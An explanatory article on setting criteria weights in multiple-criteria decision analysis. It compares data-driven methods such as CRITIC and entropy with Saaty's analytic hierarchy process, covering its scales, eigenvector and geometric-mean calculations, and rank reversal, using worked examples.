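# The analytic hierarchy process and data-driven weighting: two ways to set the weights in a decision

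## Criteria, scores and weights

Multiple-criteria decision analysis is a branch of operations research and decision theory that deals with choices in which several things matter and no option is best on all of them. A family buying a car, for example, has to weigh price against safety and running costs. The cars are the alternatives, and price, safety and running costs are the criteria. The usual method is to score every alternative on every criterion, multiply each score by a weight that reflects how much the criterion matters, and add up the results. The alternative with the highest total ranks first.

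The scores can often be taken from records, but the weights cannot, and there are two broad ways to get them. One is to ask people. The best-known method of this kind is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. A decision maker compares the criteria two at a time, and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights. The other way is to compute the weights from the scores themselves, usually giving more weight to criteria on which the alternatives differ more. Entropy weighting and CRITIC are two common methods of this kind. Most of the literature uses "subjective" for weights from people and "objective" for weights from scores. The terms "judged weights" and "data-driven weights" describe where the weights come from without implying which are better.

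### Eight firms and three criteria

Danae Diakoulaki, George Mavrotas and Lefteris Papayannakis introduced CRITIC in a 1995 paper, *Determining Objective Weights in Multiple Criteria Problems*, and tried it on eight Greek pharmaceutical firms. They scored each firm on profitability (return on capital, in per cent), market share (in per cent) and productivity (added value per employee). Their earlier analysis of a large sample of firms in the same industry, *A multicriteria approach for evaluating the performance of industrial firms*, supported this choice of criteria. They had found profitability the most representative single measure for ranking companies and also singled out labour productivity and market share.

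A decision matrix is a table with a row for each alternative and a column for each criterion, like the one below. Higher values are better on all three criteria here.

| Firm | Return on capital | Market share | Added value per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.0 | 1.08 | 4.33 |
| B | 20.7 | 0.26 | 4.34 |
| C | 16.3 | 1.98 | 2.53 |
| D | 9.0 | 3.29 | 1.65 |
| E | 5.4 | 2.77 | 2.33 |
| F | 4.0 | 4.12 | 1.21 |
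| G | −6.1 | 3.52 | 2.10 |
| H | −34.6 | 3.31 | 0.98 |

No firm leads on every criterion. A has by far the best return but the second-smallest market share. B is narrowly the most productive but has the smallest share. F sells the most but adds little value per employee. Only H is easy to judge. F and G both beat it on every criterion, so no set of positive weights can put it first.

### Putting the scores on one scale

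Adding the three columns as they stand would make no sense. A return of 61 would swamp a market share of 4.12 simply because the numbers are bigger. Analysts therefore rescale the scores first, a step called normalisation. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, a study of the indices that rank countries and universities, give min-max normalisation as the most common approach. It works on one column at a time:

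normalised score = (score − lowest score in the column) / (highest score in the column − lowest score in the column)

The worst firm on each criterion gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall proportionally in between. For a criterion where less is better, such as cost, the numerator becomes the highest score minus the firm's score. The unit of measurement cancels out, so added value in drachmas gives the same result as added value in dollars.

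Return on capital runs from −34.6 to 61, a range of 95.6 points. Firm C's return of 16.3 lies 50.9 points above the bottom, and 50.9 / 95.6 = 0.532. (The 1995 paper prints 0.524, which is a slip.) Market share has a range of 3.86 and added value a range of 3.36. The whole table becomes:

| Firm | Return on capital | Market share | Added value per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.212 | 0.997 |
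| B | 0.578 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.532 | 0.446 | 0.461 |
| D | 0.456 | 0.785 | 0.199 |
| E | 0.418 | 0.650 | 0.402 |
| F | 0.404 | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| G | 0.298 | 0.845 | 0.333 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.790 | 0.000 |

Min-max scaling values every point of return equally, so a firm whose return rises from −30 to −20 gains as much in score as one whose return rises from 50 to 60. The British government accepts this simplification in its guide for officials, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, which uses the same scaling from 0 to 100. A fuller analysis would draw a curve for each criterion, so that equal gains could count for less at higher levels.

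*Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) sets out four normalisations: min-max, and division by the column's maximum, its sum, or the square root of its sum of squares. The last three do not move the worst score to zero, and they are awkward to use when a column contains negative numbers, as the return on capital column does here.

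### The weighted sum

The weights are numbers that sum to 1, one for each criterion. To get an alternative's total, multiply its normalised score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and add the results. This weighted sum remains the textbook starting point. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026) notes that it assumes the criteria are independent in people's preferences. For example, how much a decision maker values an extra point of return must not depend on the firm's market share.

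With a weight of one third on each criterion, firm A scores (1.000 + 0.212 + 0.997) / 3 = 0.736. The next table gives the equal-weight totals. Its last two columns show the results with 60 per cent of the weight on market share and 20 per cent on each of the others.

| Firm | Total, equal weights | Rank | Total, 60% on market share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.736 | 1 | 0.527 | 5 |
| B | 0.526 | 2 | 0.316 | 8 |
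| C | 0.480 | 7 | 0.466 | 7 |
| D | 0.480 | 6 | 0.602 | 3 |
| E | 0.490 | 5 | 0.554 | 4 |
| F | 0.491 | 4 | 0.694 | 1 |
| G | 0.492 | 3 | 0.633 | 2 |
| H | 0.263 | 8 | 0.474 | 6 |

Under equal weights, A is clearly first and H clearly last. The five firms from third to seventh place lie within 0.013 of one another, so their order means very little; D finishes ahead of C by less than 0.001. Under the heavier weight on market share, A falls to fifth and B drops from second place to last. The raw scores are the same in both cases, which is why so much effort has gone into working out where weights should come from.

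B's second place also depends on the decision to add the weighted scores. In a weighted sum, strength on one criterion can make up for any weakness on another, and B's productivity makes up for its market share, the smallest of the eight. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, call such a rule fully compensatory and contrast it with the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and which the United Nations uses for its Human Development Index. With a geometric mean, B's min-max score of zero for market share would make its overall score zero, and B would tie with H for last place.

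### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, the weights set how much of one criterion a decision maker would give up for a certain amount of another. Equal weights therefore do not necessarily mean that the criteria are equally important, although it is natural to read them that way.

With equal weights on the three criteria, raising a firm's return on capital by one percentage point raises its normalised score by 1/95.6 and its total by one third of that, about 0.0035. Raising its market share by one point adds one third of 1/3.86 to the total, about 0.0864, which is 24.8 times as much. Using equal weights for these eight firms therefore means valuing one point of market share the same as about 25 points of return on capital or, equivalently, valuing the full 3.86-point range of market shares the same as the full 95.6-point range of returns. Few people would choose that rate if asked directly.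 In general, the value of a point on any criterion is the criterion's weight divided by its range, and the ratio of two such values is the rate of exchange between the criteria. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution, and in a weighted sum it is the same for strong and weak firms.

The range in that formula comes from the alternatives that happen to be in the table. Suppose the analyst drops firm H, which seems harmless, since H could never have won. The lowest return is now G's −6.1, and the range shrinks from 95.6 points to 67.1. The range of market shares stays at 3.86. The same equal weights now make a point of market share worth 67.1 / 3.86, or about 17 points of return. Nobody has changed their mind about anything, and the rate has moved from 25 to 17. (The order of the remaining firms changes too, with G falling from third place to last, an instance of what the literature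 calls rank reversal.)

To keep the same trade-offs after H is removed, leaving seven firms, the analyst would have to change the three equal weights to roughly 0.27 for return, 0.38 for market share and 0.35 for added value. A weight therefore has no meaning apart from the normalisation used with it.

Changing the scaling formula has the same effect as changing the set of firms. If the analyst keeps all eight firms but divides each column by its maximum, equal weights make a point of market share worth 61 / 4.12, or about 15 points of return, and G drops from third place to seventh. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns users of weighted averages, including AHP users, that the ranking depends on the scales chosen for the scores even when the weights stay the same.

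The British guide therefore says that weights must not be based on the importance of the criteria alone. In its example of buying a family car, safety should get a small weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, even if the buyer considers safety very important. Under min-max, the formula stretches even a trivial difference in safety to the full distance from 0 to 1, and only a small weight can offset this. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which participants look at the gap between the worst and best alternatives on each criterion, give 100 to the gap that matters most to them, and rate the other gaps against it. For the eight firms, participants would judge whether going from a loss of 34.6 per cent to a return of 61 per cent matters more than going from 0.26 to 4.12 per cent of the market, and by how much.

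Even when everyone accepts the rate of exchange between criteria, it does not determine how strongly each criterion influences the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who grades her staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and with scores rescaled to vary equally. If teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation between the final grade and publications is 0.23, against 0.66 for each of the other two. Publications therefore influence the grade much less than teaching or administration does. The effect is stronger still among the Greek firms. With equal weights, the total has a correlation of 0.96 with return on capital and of −0.52 with market share. Although market share carries a third of the weight, firms with a larger share tend to rank lower because they tend to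 do badly on the other two criteria.

Weights can be read as exchange rates between criteria when the scores are combined in a weighted sum. Choo, Schoner and Wedley (1999), in *Interpretation of criteria weights in multicriteria decision making*, point out that weights mean different things under different aggregation rules, and that many decision makers misunderstand or neglect this.

### Where the two families come from

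The judged family of methods is older than AHP, since people have long divided points among criteria by hand. Its most influential method comes from Saaty (1977), *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*. Saaty considered deriving weights for a set of items "according to importance" a fundamental problem of decision theory. In his method, a person judges how many times more important one item is than the other in every pair, and the method finds the weights whose ratios best fit all the judgments together. He expected the judgments to contradict one another to some extent, so he included a measure of how much they do.

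The main tool of data-driven weighting, entropy, comes from communication engineering. In 1948 Claude Shannon defined the entropy of a probability distribution as a measure of uncertainty that is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. *A Combined AHP-Entropy Method for Deriving Subjective and Objective Criteria Weights* (Al-Aomar, 2010) traces its use for weighting criteria to work by Milan Zeleny in 1974 and Peter Nijkamp in 1977. The method became standard in the field through Hwang and Yoon's 1981 survey, *Multiple Attribute Decision Making Methods and Applications A State-of-the-Art Survey*, and Zeleny's 1982 textbook, *Multiple Criteria Decision Making*. *Specific character of objective methods for determining weights of criteria* (Mukhametzyanov, 2021) credits Zeleny with proposing either entropy or the standard deviation as a measure of how strongly a criterion distinguishes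 the alternatives. CRITIC followed in 1995 and also accounts for how much the criteria overlap.

If all eight firms had the same market share, market share could not help to rank them, and its weight would be irrelevant. Data-driven methods extend this reasoning to less extreme cases, so that the less the firms differ on a criterion, the less it should count. Swing weighting also takes the differences into account, but people then judge how much those differences matter to them, a step that a calculation from the decision matrix alone cannot include. Any set of weights, however obtained, fixes how many points of return a point of market share is worth. The two families of methods differ on whether the scores alone can settle that rate or whether somebody with a stake in the decision has to.

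## Pairwise comparisons and the 1-to-9 scale

Before comparing anything in pairs, users of AHP lay out the problem as a hierarchy, with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the alternatives at the bottom. Broad criteria can be divided into subcriteria. R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describes a hierarchy for the Finnish parliament's decision on what type of power plant to build. The goal was the nation's welfare. The three criteria were the national economy; health, safety and the environment; and political factors. Each had three subcriteria, such as cheap electricity or the risk of accidents. The alternatives were a coal-fired plant, a nuclear plant and no big power plants.

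Judges compare the items on one level with respect to one item on the level above. The Finnish members of parliament had to compare the three criteria by their importance to the nation's welfare, then the three subcriteria under each criterion, and then the three alternatives under each of the nine subcriteria. That makes 13 sets of three items and 39 pairwise comparisons. The hierarchy for the Greek firms has only one layer of criteria, with overall performance at the top, profitability, market share and productivity below it, and the eight firms at the bottom.

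### The question and the answers

For each pair, the judge says which item has more of the quality in question, and how much more. The answer is a phrase, and each phrase stands for a number. Saaty set out these in 1977:

| Number | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal importance | Both items contribute equally to the goal |
| 3 | Weak importance of one over another | Experience and judgment slightly favour one |
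| 5 | Essential or strong importance | Experience and judgment strongly favour one |
| 7 | Demonstrated importance | One is strongly favoured, and practice has shown its dominance |
| 9 | Absolute importance | The evidence for one is as strong as it can be |

The even numbers are for compromises between two phrases. By 1987 R. W. Saaty was using "moderate" for 3, "very strong" for 7 and "extreme" for 9, and allowed decimals such as 1.1 and 1.2 for items that are nearly equal.

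The judge compares each pair only once, because the reverse comparison is the reciprocal. If one stone is five times as heavy as another, the second weighs one fifth as much as the first, and AHP treats importance the same way. When R. W. Saaty's son was choosing a college, he preferred ambience very strongly to location, so the cell for ambience against location got a 7 and the cell for location against ambience got 1/7.

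For the Greek firms, suppose a judge considers profitability strongly more important than market share (5) and weakly more important than productivity (3), and productivity weakly more important than market share (3). These invented judgments give the following pairwise comparison matrix, in which each entry shows how many times more important the row item is than the column item.

| | Profitability | Market share | Productivity |
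|---|---|---|---|
| Profitability | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Market share | 1/5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Productivity | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |

The diagonal holds 1s because each criterion is as important as itself. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three criteria need three judgments. Comparing the eight firms with one another would take 28 judgments on each criterion, or 84 across the three criteria, but the scores here come from the firms' accounts.

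The judge rated profitability 3 times as important as productivity, and productivity 3 times as important as market share. These answers imply that profitability is 9 times as important as market share, but the judge said 5. A matrix is consistent if it contains no such conflicts, meaning that *a*<sub>ij</sub> × *a*<sub>jk</sub> = *a*<sub>ik</sub> for every three items *i*, *j* and *k*. A perfectly consistent judge would need to give only *n* − 1 answers, since the rest would follow. Saaty asks for every comparison because the extra answers carry information and expose conflicts. He pointed out that some conflict is natural. In a tournament, a team can lose to a second team, which has lost to a third, and still beat the third.

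The wording of the question also matters. Asking whether profitability is more important than market share leaves out the ranges of the two criteria, and a weight in a weighted sum has no meaning without them. Salo and Hämäläinen (1996), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argue that judges should compare differences in value between actual alternatives, which is close to swing weighting. They thought it unclear how much people already think about such differences when they answer the standard question.

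### Why the scale stops at nine

Saaty wanted a scale that could express every shade of feeling people have when they compare two things. The scale starts at 1, for equality, and rises in steps of one. He based its upper limit on a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, which he took to show that people cannot compare more than about seven objects at once, plus or minus two, without confusion. Saaty reasoned that a judge has to keep all the levels of the scale in mind together, so there should be at most nine. He applied the same limit to the number of items in one matrix. In *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1999), he also justified nine levels by arguing that people sort their responses into high, medium and low, and can then divide each of these into high, medium and low again.

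When items differ by far more than nine to one, Saaty sorts them into clusters of similar size, with neighbouring clusters sharing an item. His 1999 example compares the volume of an unripe cherry tomato with that of a large watermelon. In the first cluster, the cherry tomato gets a weight of 0.07, a small green tomato 0.28 and a lime 0.65. In the second, the lime gets 0.08, a grapefruit 0.22 and a honeydew melon 0.70. The honeydew is therefore 0.70 / 0.08 = 8.75 times the lime, or 5.69 on the scale of the first cluster. In the third cluster, the large watermelon is six times the honeydew, which makes it 34.14 on the first cluster's scale, or about 488 cherry tomatoes. No single comparison goes beyond the 1-to-9 scale, but the ratios multiply along the chain, and so do any errors in them.

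### Words that stand for ratios

In *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Holder (1990) objected that decision makers who see only the phrases do not know they are estimating ratios. If someone calls profitability "weakly" more important than productivity, AHP counts it as three times as important, which might surprise that person. Holder saw no reason why people should not simply give whatever numbers they like. Saaty's 1977 question does mention the values 1 to 9, so the objection applies mainly to questionnaires that use only the words.

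Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, tested what people mean by the phrases. Subjects adjusted the heights of bars to show the ratio each phrase expressed, and also used the phrases to compare the areas of different shapes. The meaning of a phrase varied between people and with the set of things being compared. Specialists also differ in how they use the words. "Moderate" stands for 3 in R. W. Saaty's table, while "moderately more preferable" stands for 7 in Obata and Shiraishi (2026), *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*.

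The phrases also give odd results when combined. If A is weakly more important than B, and B weakly more important than C, consistency requires 3 × 3 = 9, so A must be absolutely more important than C. Holder thought this distorted ordinary English. The judge of the Greek firms ran into this problem. Calling profitability "strongly" more important than market share seems a sensible way to combine two weak preferences, but it is inconsistent in AHP because "strongly" stands for 5, not 9.

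### Judgments the scale cannot express

Even judges who know they are giving ratios cannot always be consistent on this scale. In Holder's example, a person judges A to be twice as important as B and three times as important as C. B should then be 1.5 times as important as C, but the scale offers only 1 or 2. The decimals that R. W. Saaty allowed for close items would solve this case, but not one that calls for 2.5. The upper limit of 9 can also force inconsistency. If A is 5 times as important as B, and B is 3 times as important as C, then A should be 15 times as important as C, but the judge can give no more than 9.

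Obata and Shiraishi (2021), in *Computational Study of Characteristic Polynomial of 4th Order PCM in AHP*, measured how rare perfect consistency is. Comparing four items takes six judgments, each with 17 possible values (1 to 9 and the reciprocals of 2 to 9), which gives 17<sup>6</sup> = 24,137,569 possible matrices. They checked all of them by computer and found 343 consistent ones. They noticed that 343 is seven cubed but could not explain why.

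The exact number is in fact 353, and it can be worked out by hand. Every entry in a consistent matrix is the ratio of two weights. The larger weight of any pair must therefore be a whole multiple of the smaller, and no weight can be more than nine times the smallest. Take the smallest as 1. The weights of the four items can then show:

- one value, with all four equal: 1 matrix
- two values, 1 and any number from 2 to 9: 8 choices with 14 arrangements each, or 112 matrices
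- three values, such as 1, 2 and 6: 6 choices with 36 arrangements each, or 216 matrices
- four values, which have to be 1, 2, 4 and 8: 24 matrices

The program checked whether a computed decimal was exactly zero, so it probably missed the other ten because of rounding error. With either count, about one matrix in 70,000 is consistent. With three items, as for the firms' criteria, 85 of the 4,913 possible matrices are consistent.

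These figures show how few sets of answers can be fully consistent on this scale, so some of the inconsistency that AHP measures comes from the scale rather than the judge. They do not show how often people are inconsistent, because real judges do not fill in matrices at random.

### Rival scales

Holder proposed replacing the scale's equal steps with equal ratios. His scale runs 1, *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on, where *a* is the smallest ratio the judge can detect and the last term is the largest ratio in the problem. "Weak" could stand for *a*², "strong" for *a*⁴ and "absolute" for *a*⁸. Two weak preferences then combine into a strong one, because *a*² × *a*² = *a*⁴.

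Freerk Lootsma, a Dutch mathematician, had already developed a geometric scale of this kind, and he built a multiplicative version of AHP around it. He usually set the step at √2 for comparing criteria and 2 for comparing alternatives. An advantage of geometric scales is that changing the step does not change the ranking of the items.

Salo and Hämäläinen objected that the 1-to-9 scale produces unevenly spaced weights. With only two items, a judgment of *x* gives the preferred one a weight of *x*/(*x* + 1). Moving from 1 to 2 raises that weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.889 to 0.900. *Judgment Scales of the Analytical Hierarchy Process* (2018) reports that the first increase is 15 times as large as the second. A judge who finds two criteria nearly equal therefore has few weights to choose from. Salo and Hämäläinen's balanced scale derives its ratios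 from evenly spaced weights of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.90.

The table shows the number each phrase would stand for on each scale. It sets the top of Holder's scale at 9 and uses Lootsma's step for criteria. The last column is the inverse linear scale, whose values are 9 divided by each whole number from 9 down to 1.

| Phrase | 1 to 9 | Holder | Lootsma | Balanced | Inverse linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
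| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak | 3 | 1.73 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| Strong | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| Demonstrated | 7 | 5.20 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Absolute | 9 | 9 | 16 | 9 | 9 |

The judge of the Greek firms is consistent or nearly so on all four rival scales. On the two geometric scales, two weak preferences multiply to exactly the value for "strong". On the balanced scale they multiply to 2.25, where "strong" is 2.33, and on the inverse linear scale they multiply to 1.65, where "strong" is 1.80.

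Consistency cannot show which scale is right, however, because the three answers are perfectly consistent on a geometric scale with any step. The weights depend heavily on the step. Profitability gets a weight of 0.52 on Holder's scale with a top of 9, 0.57 with a step of √2, and 0.76 with a step of 2. The order of the criteria stays the same, as Lootsma wanted, but the rates of exchange between them change.

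The balanced scale also has a flaw, because its weights are evenly spaced only when there are two items. *Why the AHP Balanced Scale is not balanced*, an article on the AHP website BPMSG, gives an example with seven criteria. If one is strongly more important than each of the other six, which are equally important, it gets 45 per cent of the weight on the 1-to-9 scale and 28 per cent on the balanced scale. A version of the balanced scale corrected for the number of criteria gives it 37 per cent.

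Others would shorten the scale. *A different perspective on a scale for pairwise comparisons* (2015) makes a mathematical case for stopping at 3, based on a constant of about 3.33 from earlier work on pairwise comparisons. With that limit, the judge of the firms could not have entered a 5. The paper adds that people can hardly rate their own pain meaningfully from 1 to 100.

No scale has done best in every experiment. Pöyhönen and colleagues found that some of the alternatives gave more accurate estimates than the 1-to-9 scale and made the matrices less inconsistent. Cavallo and Ishizaka (2022), in *Evaluating scales for pairwise comparisons*, compared eight scales on problems of different sizes and found that the inverse linear scale matched people's verbal judgments best, though they limit this finding to their own way of measuring the match. On that scale "weak" means about 1.3 times as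 important, which suggests that people use the word for a difference well short of the three times it stands for on the 1-to-9 scale. Geometric scales did poorly on a different test, a choice between two extreme options and a compromise. Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2009), in *Influence of aggregation and measurement scale on ranking a compromise alternative*, found that the compromise never won when they used a geometric scale with weighted sums.

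Practice has changed little. *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making*, an article that compares Lootsma's multiplicative version with the original, reports that Lootsma's never became as popular. Salo and Hämäläinen advise analysts to rerun a problem with different scales and check whether the result changes.

### Saaty's defence

Saaty's main argument for the 1-to-9 scale was empirical. In 1977 he reported comparing it with 25 other scales on five problems with known answers, including estimates of distance, brightness and national wealth. It did best overall, though it did not always give the most consistent matrices. He added that a good judge gets good results with any scale.

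In 1999 Saaty also gave a theoretical argument from the psychology of perception. Ernst Weber had found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it grows by a fixed percentage. Someone who can just tell 20 grams from 21 needs 42 grams to notice a difference from 40. Successive noticeable stimuli therefore form a geometric series with a constant ratio *a*. Gustav Fechner concluded that the sensations they cause rise in equal steps, and Saaty divided each sensation by the first to get 1, 2, 3 and so on. The argument supports his scale only if the matrix is meant to record sensations. Saaty defines the entries as estimates of the ratio between two weights, and if the weights correspond to the stimuli, the same series gives 1, *a*, *a*², which is Holder's scale.

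Some people wanted finer values near the bottom of the scale, such as 1.3 in place of 2. Saaty asked them to imagine comparing two people with one person and calling the ratio 1.3. The example works because people, unlike importance, can be counted, so it doesn't settle the dispute over which number a word like "weak" should stand for.

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, dismissed the proposed changes as passing suggestions made without proof of improvement or validation examples. They did not cite the experiment that Pöyhönen and colleagues had published twelve years earlier. They quoted the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who wrote that introspection suggests people can represent the numbers 1 to 9 "with actual acuity". That remark is about digits and does not show that people attach the digit 3 to the word "weak".

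## Calculating weights from the comparisons

Saaty's calculation starts from a judge who makes no mistakes. Suppose the true weights of the firms' criteria are 0.6 for profitability, 0.1 for market share and 0.3 for productivity, and the judge somehow knows this. Each answer is then the ratio of two weights, *w*<sub>i</sub>/*w*<sub>j</sub>, and the pairwise comparison matrix looks like this:

| | Profitability | Market share | Productivity |
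|---|---|---|---|
| Profitability | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Market share | 1/6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Productivity | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |

Here, dividing any column by its sum gives the weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Saaty used another property of the matrix, which he could adapt to judges who make mistakes. Multiplying each entry in a row by the weight of its column and adding the products gives three times the weight of that row's criterion. The total is 1 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.8 for profitability, 0.3 for market share and 0.9 for productivity.

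The reason is that each term in a row estimates the same thing. If profitability is six times as important as market share, and market share weighs 0.1, then profitability should weigh 0.6. Going through productivity also gives 0.6, and a perfect judge's estimates always agree in this way. With *n* items there are *n* identical estimates in each row, so that

*Aw* = *nw*

where *A* is the matrix and *w* the column of weights. Mathematicians call a vector that a matrix only stretches an eigenvector, and the stretching factor its eigenvalue.

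### When the judgments conflict

The judge of the Greek firms answered 5, 3 and 3 where the perfect judge answered 6, 2 and 3. No weights satisfy *Aw* = 3*w* for these answers. The weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 now give row totals of 2.0, 0.32 and 0.8, which are 3.33, 3.2 and 2.67 times the weights.

Saaty's next step uses the fact that small changes in the entries of a matrix cause only small changes in its eigenvalues. A perfect judge's matrix has one eigenvalue equal to *n*, and all the others are zero. A slightly mistaken judge's matrix should therefore have one eigenvalue close to *n* and the rest close to zero. Saaty put this largest eigenvalue, λ<sub>max</sub>, in the place of *n* and took the weights from

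*Aw* = λ<sub>max</sub>*w*

The row totals must still all be the same multiple of the weights, but the multiple no longer has to be *n*.

A theorem by the German mathematician Oskar Perron guarantees that this equation has exactly one solution with positive weights that sum to 1. Any square matrix of positive numbers has a largest eigenvalue that is itself positive, and the matching eigenvector has only positive entries. Only that eigenvector and its positive multiples have this property. Saaty proved that λ<sub>max</sub> is never less than *n* and equals *n* only for a consistent matrix, and he based the consistency ratio on this.

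The simplest way to find the principal eigenvector is repeated multiplication. Start from any positive guess, compute the row totals, rescale them to sum to 1, and use the result as the next guess. For the judge of the Greek firms, starting from equal weights:

| Round | Profitability | Market share | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.605 | 0.103 | 0.291 |
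| 2 | 0.640 | 0.103 | 0.257 |
| 3 | 0.637 | 0.105 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.637 | 0.105 | 0.258 |

In the first round every comparison counts equally. From the second round on, each comparison counts in proportion to the weight of the criterion being compared against, so profitability's total gains less from being 5 times as important as market share than from being 3 times as important as productivity. Saaty (1991), in *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, advises stopping when the change from one round to the next falls below a small value chosen in advance. Here three rounds are enough for three decimal places, and λ<sub>max</sub> is 3.039.

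These weights imply that profitability is 6.08 times as important as market share and 2.47 times as important as productivity, and that productivity is 2.47 times as important as market share. The judge's answers were 5, 3 and 3, respectively. Each implied ratio differs from the judge's answer by the same factor, 1.22, because with three items the eigenvector always spreads the inconsistency evenly across the comparisons.

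With the judged weights and min-max scores, one point of market share counts as much as about 4 points of return on capital, compared with 25 under equal weights.

### The geometric mean

The main rival method needs no eigenvalues. Multiply the *n* entries in a row together, take the *n*th root, and divide by the sum of these roots over all the rows:

*w*<sub>i</sub> = (*a*<sub>i1</sub> × *a*<sub>i2</sub> × … × *a*<sub>in</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup> / sum of the same expression for every row

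Multiplying the entries in each row of the example gives 15, 1/15 and 1. The cube roots of these products are 2.466, 0.405 and 1, which sum to 3.872. Dividing each root by this sum gives weights of 0.637, 0.105 and 0.258. With three items, the two methods always give the same weights.

G. Crawford and C. Williams set out a separate justification for the geometric mean in 1985. The method gives the weights whose ratios are closest to the judgments, as measured by the sum of squared differences between their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a ratio that is twice the judgment is as far from it as one that is half the judgment.

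Saaty treated the geometric mean as a quick approximation to the eigenvector. He warned in 1991 that analysts should use the eigenvector itself for anything important, because even a close approximation can reverse a ranking. With four or more items, the two methods sometimes give different rankings, and much of the theoretical literature favours the geometric mean. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, list five weaknesses of the eigenvector that the geometric mean does not share. They add that nobody knows how often most of these problems arise in practice, or whether they are confined to very inconsistent matrices.

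### Asking the question backwards

In AHP, a judge estimates how much more important one item is than another. The judge could just as well estimate how much less important the second is than the first. A judge who thinks the same way in both cases gives the same numbers, but the rows and columns of the matrix are swapped. The eigenvector of the swapped matrix measures how unimportant each item is, so the reciprocals of its entries, rescaled to sum to 1, also give a set of weights.

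With three items, or with consistent answers, the two questions lead to the same weights. With four or more items and inconsistent answers, the weights can differ, as Johnson, Beine and Wang pointed out two years after Saaty's paper. The next table shows three sets of weights beside a matrix that Dodd, Donegan and McMaster published in 1995. The matrix has a consistency ratio of about 0.08, within Saaty's limit of 0.1.

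| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eigenvector, "how much better" | Eigenvector, "how much worse" | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0.366 | 0.406 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0.390 | 0.364 | 0.373 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.167 | 0.151 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 1 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

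Item 2 ranks first if the judge says how much better one item is than another, but item 1 ranks first if the judge says how much worse it is. This is called right-left asymmetry, because the second set of weights comes from the left eigenvector of the original matrix. It arises because the eigenvector method adds the entries in a row, and the reciprocal of a sum is not the sum of the reciprocals. The geometric mean gives the same weights either way because it multiplies the entries, and the reciprocal of a product is the product of the reciprocals.

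In *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*, Csató (2023) measured how far the three sets of weights differ in 18 million simulated matrices. He drew random weights between 1 and 9, built the corresponding consistent matrix, and disturbed every entry by a random amount. He made a million matrices for each combination of six sizes, from four to nine items, and three strengths of disturbance.

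When the consistency ratio was below 0.1, the geometric mean lay almost exactly halfway between the two eigenvector solutions. In more than 98 per cent of these matrices, it was at least as close to Saaty's weights as the backwards version was. With seven or more items and a consistency ratio of about 0.1, the average rank correlation between the two eigenvector solutions was about 0.9, so they gave opposite orders for roughly one pair of items in twenty.

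The conclusion from an earlier, much smaller simulation was that only items with nearly equal weights change places. Csató found a counterexample with five items and a consistency ratio just under 0.1. The top two items get weights of 0.381 and 0.332 from one question, and 0.334 and 0.378 from the other. Such cases seem to be rare, but an analyst can check for them by running the calculation both ways.

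### Intensity, monotonicity and fit

The numbers chosen to represent the judges' words can also change an eigenvector ranking. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found an example in a NASA manual on the design of the Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon. Astronauts compared 20 features of the living quarters in pairs, marking only which was more important or that the two were equal. NASA counted "more important" as 2.

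Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the weights for the first six features with other numbers. At 2, trash removal weighs slightly more than a room table, 0.163 to 0.162. At 6, the table weighs more, 0.147 to 0.137, although the astronauts' answers are the same. The order flips between 3 and 4. The geometric mean gives the two features equal weights at every setting. Mazurek and Calvo prove that its order can never change in this way, because raising every entry to a power raises every weight to that power before rescaling.

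The consistency ratio makes this example less worrying. It is 0.08 when "more important" counts as 2, about 0.2 when it counts as 3 and about 0.6 when it counts as 6. When the order flips, the ratio is already well above the level at which Saaty would ask the judges to reconsider their comparisons.

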